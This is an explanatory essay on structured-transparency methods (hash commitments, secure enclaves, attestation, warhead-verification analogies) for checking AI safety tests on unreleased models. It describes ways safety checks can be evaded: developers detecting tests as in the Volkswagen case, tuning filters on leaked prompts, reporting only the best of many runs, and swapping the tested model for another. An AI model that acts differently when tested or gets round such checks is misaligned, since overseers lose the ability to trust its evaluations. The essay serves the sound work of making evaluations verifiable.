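# Structured-transparency protocols for checking AI safety tests on unreleased models

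## Why one developer cannot simply check another's safety test

Structured transparency is the practice of arranging a flow of information so that chosen parties learn only chosen facts, for agreed purposes. One proposed use is checking the safety tests that AI companies run on their models before release. Companies publish their results, but an outsider who wants to confirm one needs information the company keeps secret: the model itself, the code around it, and often the test questions. Structured transparency aims to let the outsider confirm the result without learning those secrets.

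Suppose Company A is developing a language model and says that a filter on it blocks requests for help with biological weapons. Company B, a competitor, wants to know whether that is true, and so does an independent auditor. The model consists of a very large file of learned numbers, called weights, and software to run it. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. A saves the weights at intervals during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. The checkpoint A tested in March may not be the one it sells in June. The filter is a safety feature, a term that also covers behaviour trained into the weights, such as refusing requests. The test, or evaluation, is a set of prompts and a rule for scoring the answers. A is the developer, and anyone who tests the model or checks the test (B, the auditor, a government institute) is an evaluator.

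A will not show B the weights, because a competitor would benefit most from them. B may also have good test questions that it doesn't want to show A. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to hide and R_E what the evaluator needs from the owner. Let P_E be what the evaluator wants to hide and R_M what the owner needs from the evaluator. The problem exists when P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M are both non-empty. For A and B, the weights, or at least proof of which weights A tested, fall in P_M ∩ R_E. The other overlap is less obvious, since A has no real need to read B's questions. But A does need assurance that B is staying within the agreed bounds, and the easy way to get it is to watch B work, which shows A the questions.

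### Five claims inside one sentence

A's statement about its filter bundles several claims together. A check may have to establish any of these:

- which model the evaluator tested, including the filters and settings around the weights
- which test ran, down to the prompts and the scoring rule
- whether the developer reported every result
- whether the tested model is the one that the company later uses or releases
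- whether the test was hard enough to mean anything

Identifying the model takes more than identifying its weights. Anthropic says its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A check that covered only the weights would miss those safeguards, which are what A is making claims about. Answers can also come from more than one model. The DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on a test called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of tasks and handed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, partway through. The switch was recorded in a separate log event and not in the response, so an evaluator who read only the responses would have unknowingly scored a mixture of two models.

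Scoring rules matter because a developer can optimize for them. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who measures a classifier only by its true positive rate, which the developer can raise by making the classifier worse in other ways. A filter that blocks every request would get a perfect score on this measure, even though it also blocks every harmless request.

A released model can differ greatly from the version that was tested. ARC Prize Foundation's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives scores for two versions of OpenAI's o3 on a set of abstract puzzles. The preview version, which the foundation tested in December 2024, scored 76 percent with limited computing power and 88 percent with far more. The version that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 41 percent at its low setting and 53 percent at its medium setting. OpenAI openly confirmed that the two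 were different models and that the public one had less computing power to draw on, but anyone who relied on the December scores to judge the April model would have greatly overestimated its performance on these puzzles.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick appeared in 2025 on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by having users vote between two anonymous answers. The site's operators then said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the ranked version to please human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The site's current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, requires a company that wants an early listing to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the listing if the two turn out to differ, but this safeguard works only if somebody notices the difference.

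The claim that is easiest to overlook is that the test was hard. If B sends A's model two hundred blunt requests and the filter catches them all, B has learned little about disguised requests. B also learns nothing from a perfect filter score if the underlying model knows nothing useful about pathogens. Evaluators call trying to bring out a model's strongest or worst behaviour "elicitation". Bucknall and colleagues argue that this often requires a version of the model without safeguards, both to find the upper limit of what the model can do and to measure the safeguards by comparing the two versions. Developers have good reason to restrict access to that version.

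### Who bears the risk in the ordinary arrangements

Most outside testing goes through the developer's own interface (an API), with the evaluator sending prompts to A's servers and reading the responses. A keeps the weights, so it risks little. The evaluator risks exposing its questions, which reach A in plain text (Trask, Messing and colleagues, *Double Blind Evals*, 2026). It also has to trust A about which model is running behind the interface. The makers of the ARC-AGI puzzles have organised their test around the risk of exposure. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes one set of 120 puzzles that has passed through commercial interfaces and so carries some risk of leakage. The organisers keep another 120 fully private for final competition scoring, so proprietary models are not tested on the best-protected questions.

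If A instead hands over the weights, the evaluator can run its questions on its own machines, knows exactly which file it tested, and can look inside the model, which some tests require. But A has then given away its main asset and, if the evaluator is a competitor, its design secrets too. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a leading model's unprotected weights to keep a benchmark secret. Even then, the test would not establish whether A later releases the same file.

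The usual compromise is a contract under which the evaluator uses the interface and the developer promises not to log or keep the prompts. The evaluator can sue if the developer breaks the promise, but still bears the risk. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that anyone outside a company could verify that it is keeping such a promise. *ARC Prize Verified*, the ARC Prize Foundation's testing policy, requires zero-retention agreements from every company whose models the foundation tests, and still acknowledges possible leakage over time. The foundation therefore issues a new version of the benchmark roughly every year and watches the gap between scores on public and semi-private puzzles, since a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private ones are leaking.

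A developer can also override a contract that an evaluator relies on. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days, even for customers with existing zero-retention agreements, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Evaluators temporarily had to choose between handing over their questions and not testing, and ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on those terms. Anthropic wanted the records to defend against misuse and cyberattacks, but after customers objected it offered an equivalent of zero retention with the next version, as Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* recounts.

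Some agreements are looser than that. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns the problems and has all the questions and all but 50 of the solutions, which Epoch AI was to hold back. In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI described a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the rest. The discussion contains no evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement, but a competitor has no way to check.

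In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write that either the evaluator hands over its prompts or the developer hands over its weights. They also announce Google's test of a way to avoid this choice.

### What happens when the questions leak

Benchmark contamination is the presence of test questions in a model's training data. Trask and colleagues base their case for secrecy partly on two studies of it, but these support the case less directly than one might expect.

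Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, looked for traces of two public collections of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH, in 31 models. A model that has memorised a text predicts it better than it predicts a paraphrase, so they reworded the problems and measured how much worse each model's predictions became. In their worked example, a model correctly predicts 38.47 percent of five-token snippets (a token is a word or part of one) from the original problems but only 21.52 percent from the reworded ones, a relative drop of 44.06 percent. They then compared the drop on each collection's training problems, which developers may legitimately use, with the drop on its test problems.

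They concluded that about half of the models may have gained from the training problems. Trask and colleagues cite this as strong evidence of leakage in roughly half the models, which is a firmer claim than the original. Xu and colleagues also saw signs that test problems may have leaked into many of the models they examined. For example, Qwen-1.8B, a small model, completed every sampled snippet in 25 problems from the MATH test set.

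Perhaps more tellingly, the method easily misses leaks. If both training and test problems have leaked, the two drops look alike. Aquila2-34B had accidentally trained on the whole GSM8K test set, yet the snippet check missed this because the model kept predicting "The answer is" where the original text has a row of # signs. An evaluator who suspects a leak afterwards may be unable to show it, which is a good reason to prevent one.

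In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how much a leak inflates a score. They trained small models from scratch on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 MATH test problems. Up to 10 copies, scores stayed near those of clean models, but at about 100 copies they rose sharply to the ceiling. The gains were pure memorisation, since scores fell back to the baseline when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Training on more fresh data also weakened the effect.

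These results suggest that a log file accidentally included once in a training run would have little effect on a score. However, the largest model tested had only 344 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a leading model's size, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies. For leading models, the threshold could therefore be much lower, or fresh data could erase the effect, and experiments at this scale can't show which.

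For a safety test, the greater worry is deliberate use of the prompts. If A has B's prompts, it can tune the filter on them and on paraphrases of them. Schaeffer and colleagues' results suggest keeping a reworded set in reserve, but such tuning would remove much of the value of that precaution. Bucknall and colleagues draw a comparison with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The cars' software recognised the official test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure, and let the emission controls underperform at all other times. Volkswagen could hardly have done this without knowing the test procedure in detail. Cheating is easier for an AI developer, which usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout. Some questions also need protection because a good test of weapons knowledge contains some of that knowledge.

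When a safety test is kept secret, outsiders cannot judge its quality, and the developer cannot help improve it, though developers often know best how to get the most out of their own models. Anthropic wrote after one early audit that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues prefer to give evaluators deeper access and more information about the model, and accept that evaluators will sometimes rediscover what the developer already knew. That seems right when the purpose of the audit is to provide an independent check, though it makes audits slower.

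### Reporting only the best result

Keeping the questions secret does not stop a developer from running a test many times and publishing only the best score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4, or 43 counting the site's separate ranking for image tasks. Each measured score is the true quality plus some luck, so the highest of several scores is on average higher than a single one, even if all the variants are equally good.

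To see the effect in practice, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, and that the real advantage is about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes and shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. Arena has the stronger case on the size of the effect, because the 17-point gap between identical copies is noise and Singh and colleagues never saw the scores of Meta's variants.

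But a safety test before release has no new votes coming in to correct its result. Suppose A's filter is too weak, and each version of it has a one-in-ten chance of passing B's test by luck. If A tries 27 versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁷, or about 94 percent. A could then publish a true result that is almost no evidence that its filter works. Arena's 2026 policy still lets companies test several unreleased variants anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw a model partway through.

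### Fixing a file without revealing it

A hash commitment solves part of this problem and takes little computation. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, always returns 64 characters. For the word "hello" they begin 2cf24dba, and for "Hello" they begin 185f8db3. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, the smallest change gives an unrelated one, and as far as anyone knows, there is no practical way to build a second file with the same fingerprint.

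A can bundle its weights, filter and settings in March, compute the bundle's fingerprint, or hash, and publish it. In June, an auditor with access to the released bundle can compute the hash again. If the two hashes match, A has released what it committed to, and B has learned nothing about the weights from the 64 characters A published. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each model version an arbitrary label that conveys nothing about it. A hash can serve as that label, and A cannot secretly reassign it to another file. B can commit to its questions in the same way, so that an arbitrator can later confirm that B did not change them after seeing the answers. A and B can also commit to a list of planned test runs, which makes it harder for A to leave out runs with bad results, though it does not stop A from running other tests in private.

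A hash alone does not hide contents that are short or easy to guess. If B commits to the word "pass" or "fail", A can hash both words and see which hash matches. The standard fix is for B to add a long random string before hashing and reveal it only when opening the commitment.

If A compresses the weights to run the model more cheaply, the hash also changes completely, and the new hash doesn't show whether the compression affected safety. A larger problem is that committing to a file doesn't prove A used it in the test. A could publish the hash of one model and answer B's questions with a better-behaved one. To rule that out, a person or hardware that B trusts has to confirm that the committed file produced the answers. Suitable hardware includes the enclaves used by Trask and colleagues, which encrypt data so that even the machine's operator can't read it.

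## The theory of structured transparency applied to model testing

Publishing a hash lets A prove one fact about a file and keep the rest secret. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) treats this kind of selective disclosure as a very old aim. A secret ballot gives the public the vote count without showing who voted for whom, and a bomb-sniffing dog can show that a bag is safe without anyone looking through it. In this account, a system has more structured transparency the more closely it enforces the agreed flow of information. For A's filter, the agreed flow might be that B learns what share of its dangerous requests the filter blocked, and that A learns nothing about the requests.

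### The five components

Trask and colleagues break the problem into five parts and illustrate each with the sending of a letter.

Input privacy means that someone can process information without seeing it, as the postal service does with a sealed envelope. In model testing, it allows B's requests to be processed with A's weights without either company seeing the other's contribution. Cryptographers have several ways to do this. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on data that stays encrypted, but it takes a great deal of computing power. Secure multi-party computation splits the calculation among several computers, none of which has all the data. It needs less computing power but many more messages between the machines.

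Output privacy means that whoever receives a result cannot infer the inputs from it. A letter writer achieves it by leaving sensitive things out of the letter. It is harder to maintain in a model test. Suppose B's test has 200 requests and A learns only that the filter blocked 180 of them. A then adds a crude rule that blocks every mention of anthrax, asks for a retest and gets 186. A now knows that six of the requests its filter had missed mention anthrax. By repeating this with other terms, A could learn much of what B's test contains without reading any of the requests. Results can also expose A's information. Bucknall and colleagues note that the probabilities a model gives to each possible next word make test results more precise, but also let an evaluator work out undisclosed details of the model's design.

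The main tool for output privacy is differential privacy, which adds random noise to a result so that no single record noticeably changes it. This suits averages better than safety tests. An error of a few requests hardly matters to a block rate of 90 percent, but the most important finding in a safety test may be a single request that got a usable answer about a pathogen, and differential privacy is designed to hide the effect of any one record.

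Input verification means confirming where an input came from, or that it has a certain property. A signature does this for a letter. B needs to know that the weights and filter in the test are the ones A committed to, and A may want to know that B fixed its requests before seeing any answers. In 2020 Trask and colleagues thought the tools for this were perhaps the most promising and least used of all, because they can confirm one property of a document without revealing the rest.

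Output verification means confirming that a computation was done correctly, much as a wax seal shows that nobody has tampered with a letter. B needs evidence that the block rate came from running its requests through A's model under the agreed scoring rule. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, applied the five components to AI and singled out competitors as a case where output verification could help, since a model's owner might otherwise alter the evaluation code.

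Flow governance concerns who can change the rules. As with a deposit box that needs two keys, neither A nor B should be able to add questions or demand more detailed results on its own. *Double Blind Evals* describes a system in which code runs only after both sides approve it, but whichever side sets up the enclave can still switch it off. If that side is A, the two companies also have to agree on how to count an interrupted test. Otherwise, A could regain some of its freedom to report only good results.

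Privacy and verification conflict because checking something usually means looking at it. Hall, Jay and colleagues (2021), in *Syft 0.5*, faced this problem when they tested the five components on a small scale. One party held private images of handwritten digits and the other held a private model that could read them, much like B putting secret questions to A's model. The image owner ran the first layers of the model on its own computer, then encrypted the output and sent it to the model's owner, who ran the rest. Moving more layers to the image owner cut the computing time from 4.17 seconds to 97 milliseconds, but also made the model easier to steal. Output verification was the weakest part, because the image owner had to rely on an authority that had vouched for the model's owner to know that the model was any good.

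### Copies, bundles and the auditor in the middle

Once A gives B its weights, nothing technical stops B from keeping them, running them or passing them on. Trask and colleagues call this the copy problem, and B has the same problem if it gives A its questions.

They also describe a bundling problem, in which the one fact somebody needs usually comes attached to others. A doorman who checks a guest's age on a driving licence also sees the other details on it. Cutting out the date of birth would not help, because the date alone would not prove the guest's age. Similarly, A could prove that a test took place by showing B the full log, but the log might also reveal how the filter sorts requests.

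Software is especially hard to unbundle. B wants to be sure that A's code does not copy the questions and send them out, but reading the code would also reveal A's trade secrets. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask and colleagues propose that A black out the sensitive parts and that a program check that those parts use only operations on an agreed list, such as adding two arrays of numbers. None of the listed operations can send data anywhere. B then knows which basic operations A may use, but not how A combines them, which is where the trade secrets lie.

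Bluemke and colleagues add an edit problem, which is that someone may alter a model between its audit and its delivery. Comparing hashes can reveal such a change.

The traditional remedy for all these problems is an auditor whom both sides trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points to other industries in which independent auditors review confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. If A gives the auditor its model and B gives it the questions, the auditor can run the test and announce only the block rate. Neither company receives anything else, so B can't copy A's weights.

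But the auditor now holds both companies' secrets. It could leak them, lose them to hackers or go easy on a client that pays its fees. Appointing a supervisor for the auditor leads to the recursive oversight problem, because the supervisor might need to see the same material and would then need supervision too. Bucknall and colleagues consider a neutral intermediary of this kind and expect it to be politically difficult, partly because developers would have to give up some control over the evaluation.

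Technical tools can reduce the problem by letting an auditor confirm a result without seeing what went into it, but A and B still have to trust someone. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that a cloud company and a chip manufacturer could defeat an enclave by working together. Relying on them is probably still safer than handing everything to one auditor, since a chip manufacturer has little reason to care how A's filter scored, but it is less reassuring if A also owns the cloud.

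### What each side hides and what it needs

The five components describe what a protocol has to do. The set notation of Bucknall and colleagues helps with an earlier step, which is to work out where the two sides' interests conflict. Let I_M be everything the model's owner knows and I_E everything the evaluator knows. The owner's private set P_M is a part of I_M that has nothing in common with I_E, because a fact the evaluator already knows is no longer a secret. The evaluator's required set R_E is also a part of I_M. Swapping the roles gives P_E and R_M:

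P_M ⊂ I_M, P_M ∩ I_E = ∅, R_E ⊂ I_M

P_E ⊂ I_E, P_E ∩ I_M = ∅, R_M ⊂ I_E

If only one of the overlaps P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M is non-empty, the privacy problem is one-sided, not mutual. (The paper's verbal explanation of P_M ∩ R_E accidentally swaps the two parties, but the formula is clear.) "Information" here includes access to a model or dataset, as well as assurances, such as that what the owner hands over is accurate.

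Since R_E lies inside I_M, the notation covers only what the owner, A, already knows. A may not know whether its filter would withstand a determined attacker. Even full disclosure by A could not settle that, so somebody has to run a hard test.

Whether two sets overlap also depends on how finely one describes their contents. There is a conflict if B requires "the weights", but if B requires only proof that A released the same weights it tested, A can easily provide this. Much of structured transparency consists of replacing a large item in one side's required set with a smaller one that the other side doesn't mind revealing. The arbitrary version label is one example, and one can try the same with the other items Bucknall and colleagues discuss.

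| Item | Why its holder hides it | Why the other side wants it | A narrower fact that might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and other internals (A) | They cost a great deal to produce and are open to theft and misuse | They allow stronger tests, such as an automated search for requests that get past the filter | The result of an agreed search that B never runs on its own machines |
| Architecture and training methods (A) | Competitors could copy any advances | They help to explain why the model behaves as it does | Answers to set questions, such as whether A trained the model to refuse |
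| Model version (A) | A may want to test one version and sell another, and details could reveal the design | B needs to know that the result applies to the released model | A hash or an arbitrary label |
| Safeguard details (A) | Attackers could use them to get around the filter | B wants to measure how much the safeguards achieve | Results with the filter on and with it off |
| Test questions (B) | They could end up in training data, and some contain dangerous knowledge | A wants assurance that B stays within agreed bounds | Confirmation from a third party that the questions fall within those bounds |
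| Methods and metrics (B) | A could optimize for them | A wants assurance about what B is doing with its access | Proof that B's code uses only approved operations |

Some requests for information cannot be narrowed this way. An evaluator who suspects that a training dataset contains a certain copyrighted text can ask a yes-or-no question about it, but, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, one looking for harmful material of unknown kinds has to browse the dataset. Safety tests have the same difficulty, because B can ask a narrow question only about a failure it has already thought of.

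Bucknall and colleagues find it a compelling argument that evaluators should work in the open because outsiders cannot judge a secret test. But they suggest matching the level of secrecy to the subject, with the most for national security and less elsewhere. They also suggest that an accreditation body could approve competent evaluators. The first suggestion seems sensible, but accreditation partly brings back the recursive oversight problem, because the accrediting body would probably have to see at least some of the questions.

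### Nuclear warheads and other forerunners

Arms control researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. A country that agrees to dismantle warheads has to convince inspectors that the warheads are real without showing how it builds them. Macdonald and Kemp (2018) write in *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* that concern about leaks had prevented the practical use of warhead authentication for more than fifty years. They judge a protocol by whether it accepts genuine warheads (completeness), rejects fakes (soundness) and protects secrets (privacy), and they propose a measure of how much an inspector learns. By the same criteria, a protocol for checking A's filter should pass a filter that works, fail one that does not, and reveal nothing else.

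*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston et al., 2016) describes a system that meets these criteria in a simple laboratory case. It uses detectors without electronics, because either side might tamper with electronic ones. A beam of neutrons passes through an object and produces bubbles in a row of detectors behind it, with more bubbles where more neutrons get through. This pattern would reveal the design, so before the inspection the country that owns the warhead secretly loads the detectors with the opposite pattern, putting many bubbles where the warhead will let few neutrons through. If the object is genuine, the two patterns add up to the same count in every detector, apart from random variation. Unloaded detectors would give the same result with nothing in the beam, so the inspector learns nothing about the design.

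The owner could cheat by loading a set of detectors to match a fake. This is risky because the owner has to bring one loaded set for each object, and the inspector decides at random which set goes with which object. Suppose there are ten objects, including one warhead that the inspector trusts, and the owner slips in one fake with a matching set. The random choice pairs the fake with its matching set one time in ten. Otherwise there is a mismatch, which the measurement might miss one time in ten. The owner's chance of going undetected is at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and two independent rounds would reduce it to about 0.04. Using nine fakes and nine matching sets gives the same odds.

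Philippe and colleagues arranged two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel in place of a warhead, and could distinguish arrangements that differed significantly from the original. A real inspection would depend heavily on having a trusted warhead for comparison, which the inspector might pick from a missile in active service. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out that every measurement made with this type of method is only as useful as the reference object is authentic.

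AI has no equivalent of the trusted warhead, because there is no language model that A and B both accept as safe and could compare others with. The warhead method is therefore a good analogy for checking that A released the model it tested, but a poor one for checking that the model is safe. The method also protects only the owner's secrets. The inspector can work in full view of the owner because her only secret is a random choice she hasn't yet made, whereas B has questions to keep secret from A.

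Warhead researchers have since turned to some of the same tools that AI researchers propose. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a system for tracking warheads under a treaty. The system combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Miles Brundage and colleagues asked in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) how an AI developer could verify that its competitors will follow best practices and not cut corners to get ahead. They feared that if nobody could check developers' claims about their practices, companies would compete by neglecting safety. They recommended work on independent auditing and secure AI hardware, among other things. They also noted that narrow properties are easier to verify than general ones, but general ones usually matter more to society. For example, B can check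 that a filter blocked 97 percent of a fixed set of requests, but it can't check in the same way that A's model is safe.

Three years later, Bluemke and colleagues applied the five components to AI governance. They cited a project involving Twitter, Microsoft and three governments that planned to let outside researchers audit the companies' recommendation systems with PySyft, the software that Google's double-blind pilot later used. Bluemke and colleagues also proposed a registry of audited models, with cryptographic evidence that would let users confirm that an answer came from the version that had passed the audit.

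### Which information flow should the parties want?

These tools help A and B enforce an information flow once they have agreed on one. In 2020 Trask and colleagues deliberately left open which flow is best, and warned that anyone using the tools to achieve an ideal flow must ask "ideal for whom?"

Proposals for AI testing differ on who learns what. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building checks into AI hardware and lets the developer and the evaluator learn only the final result. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, auditors see confidential material and publish their conclusions. If B learns only that A's filter failed, nobody finds out what to fix. If B learns which requests got through, it can warn A, but it also holds a working list of ways to get dangerous answers. If the public learns the result, customers can make better decisions, but A may refuse to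 take part.

A flow can also carry more information than the parties intended. If A can't see B's questions or scoring code, B could include programming tasks to find out how strong its competitor's next product is. A list of approved operations would not prevent this, because it restricts what B's code can do, not what the questions are about. Somebody would have to confirm that all the questions were about safety, and that person would be another trusted auditor.

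*When PETs misbehave* (Balsa and Shvartzshnaider, 2023) shows how privacy-enhancing technologies can enforce information flows that people have good reason to reject. One example is software that scans the messages on a phone before encrypting them and reports only illegal content. Harmless messages stay private, but the police still learn something about every user from the absence of a report, without needing a warrant. Similarly, if companies routinely publish the safety tests they pass, people will suspect that a company that publishes nothing has failed. This may be good, because it would pressure companies to take part, but A should understand it before agreeing to the first test.

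Balsa and Shvartzshnaider judge such cases by contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it comes from. Trask and colleagues had drawn on it earlier. The theory works best where norms already exist, as between doctors and patients. AI companies have few settled norms about testing each other's unreleased models, so the theory offers less guidance there.

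An information flow that suits both companies may still be bad for everyone else. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* warns that competitors who share commercially sensitive information may face antitrust problems, and that US courts have consistently rejected safety as a defence of anticompetitive behaviour.

For now, the developer has most of the say because, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, outside evaluations are voluntary. A developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can walk away. They add that a badly designed legal requirement could reverse the imbalance and endanger the model's security. Some parts of an agreement may be easier to reach than others. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) argues that rival states would find it easier to cooperate on verification mechanisms than on evaluations. If the same is true of companies, A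 and B could agree on the hardware and the cryptography long before they agree on what to test.

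## Prototype audits inside secure hardware

A and B would most likely agree to use an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment. It is meant to provide both input privacy and output verification, which A and B need because A's weights and B's questions have to be on the same machine. Enclaves are already widespread. Phones use them to recognise their owners, and cloud companies sell them as "confidential computing" (*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, 2026).

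### How an enclave works

Suppose A and B rent an enclave from a cloud company to run B's 200 requests through A's model and filter. The guarantees start with secret numbers that the chip maker burns into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private key from these numbers and uses it to sign messages. Anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key, and the chip maker publishes a certificate showing that this public key belongs to a genuine chip.

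When the enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys this key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave also encrypts anything it saves to disk. An administrator at the cloud company, who could otherwise read the memory of a rented machine, sees only encrypted data.

Encryption would be little use if the program inside the enclave simply sent B's questions to A, so B also needs to know which software is running. Software starts in layers, from the firmware (basic software that comes with the hardware) through the operating system to the program that runs the test. Each layer hashes the next one before handing over control, and the hashes go into a running value:

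new value = hash(old value, hash of the next layer)

Engineers call the final value the measurement. A change in any layer alters it, and software that loads later can't change it back.

Before sending anything else, B sends the enclave a nonce, a random number that B has never used before. The enclave replies with a report, called an attestation report and signed by the chip, that contains the measurement, B's nonce and a public key that the enclave created when it started. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks: the signature must come from a genuine chip, the measurement must match the expected software, and the nonce must be the one B sent. Without the nonce, the cloud company could save a report from an enclave running the expected software and send it again later while running something else. If all three checks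 pass, B encrypts its requests so that only this enclave can read them. A makes the same checks with its own nonce before sending the weights.

B still has to find out which software the measurement corresponds to. A compiler turns human-readable source code into a file that a computer can run. Compiling the same code twice often gives slightly different files, for instance because the compiler adds the date, and their hashes are then unrelated. A reproducible build removes these differences, so everyone who compiles the code gets the same file and the same measurement. B can read the code, compile it and compare the measurements, or leave this to others. Trask and colleagues point out that one person who rebuilds the software and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

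To be safe to rely on, the code also has to block remote logins and restrict outgoing messages. An administrator who could log in remotely after the enclave had issued its report could change the program that B had just checked. Full reproducibility is hard to achieve. In Google's 2026 pilot, the operating system's source code was open, but outsiders could not reproduce the individual builds because each one takes a private signing key as an input.

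### What A and B still have to trust

Nobody outside the chip maker can rebuild the lowest layer of firmware, because its source code is closed. Trask and colleagues accept this because A and B have to trust the chip maker to vouch for the keys anyway. They add that every customer gets the same firmware, which makes it a poor tool for targeting one of them. The chip cannot misreport its firmware version, so B can refuse to use an old one. An evaluator who accepts any version could be relying on one with publicly known flaws. In August, for example, Intel (2026) disclosed high-severity flaws in the module behind TDX, its current enclave technology, and released updates.

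A and B also have to assume that the chip maker and the cloud company won't work together against them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, points out that makers of recent enclaves gave up resistance to physical attacks to gain speed, so customers also have to trust the cloud company to guard the building.

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which need their own enclaves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the enclave in NVIDIA's H100 chip. It has keys fused in at manufacture and starts only with signed firmware, and an enclave on an ordinary processor (a CPU) verifies its reports. According to the paper, attestation might one day verify that a specific safety test was run and gave a specific result, but the technology isn't ready for that. The main reason given is that the GPU enclaves it covers protect one chip at a time, while a leading developer's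 work is spread over many. NVIDIA has suggested that its next generation will remove this limit.

B can't yet simply ask a large AI company for attested answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google and Amazon rent out enclaves but do not offer them through their main services for querying AI models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that some smaller providers do, and Microsoft has a preview version.

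### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a small working version of such a test, built at the University of Cambridge. It assumes a developer that won't share its weights, an auditor that shares its code and questions only with a regulator, and a cloud company that neither trusts.

The protocol has three steps. The first is optional and addresses the problem that compressing a model changes its hash. The developer encrypts the full model and sends it to an enclave, which makes a smaller copy by storing each weight less precisely. The enclave then hashes both versions and signs a statement that the smaller one was made from the full one.

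In the second step, the audit, the developer and the auditor each check a fresh enclave's attestation report, then send the enclave the encrypted model and test. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a sealed-off compartment, so that neither side's code can tamper with the rest of the system. It releases only one overall result. It also signs a statement linking the hashes of the model and the test to this result, and publishes the statement in a public log.

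In the third step, another enclave runs the developer's model for customers. It fetches the signed statements from the log and loads the model, but shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match. The customer then sends an encrypted prompt and gets back an answer with a signed statement that links the answer to the prompt, the model and the audit result. This lets customers check that the model answering them is the one that was tested, but only if their answers come from an enclave.

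It is safer to build this system from the paper's text than from its pseudocode. The data signed in the audit pseudocode includes the hashes of the model and the test but omits the result, so a dishonest party could attach a genuine signature to a different score.

Schnabl and colleagues ran a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, compressed to 4 bits per weight, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on CPUs. They used 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, XSum asks for summaries of news articles, and ToxicChat has messages to chatbots, some of which try to provoke toxic answers. For comparison, they also ran the same compressed model without an enclave, and a 16-bit version on an NVIDIA L40S GPU.

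| | Enclave, 4 CPU cores | No enclave, 4 CPU cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper gives its cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for a CPU without an enclave. With the enclave, the ratio is 5.80 to 0.12, or about 48. Even so, cost would hardly deter A and B, because the test would cost less than six dollars if B's 200 requests produced answers of 500 tokens each. It would take about 15 hours, compared with eight minutes on the GPU, but that is tolerable for a one-off test.

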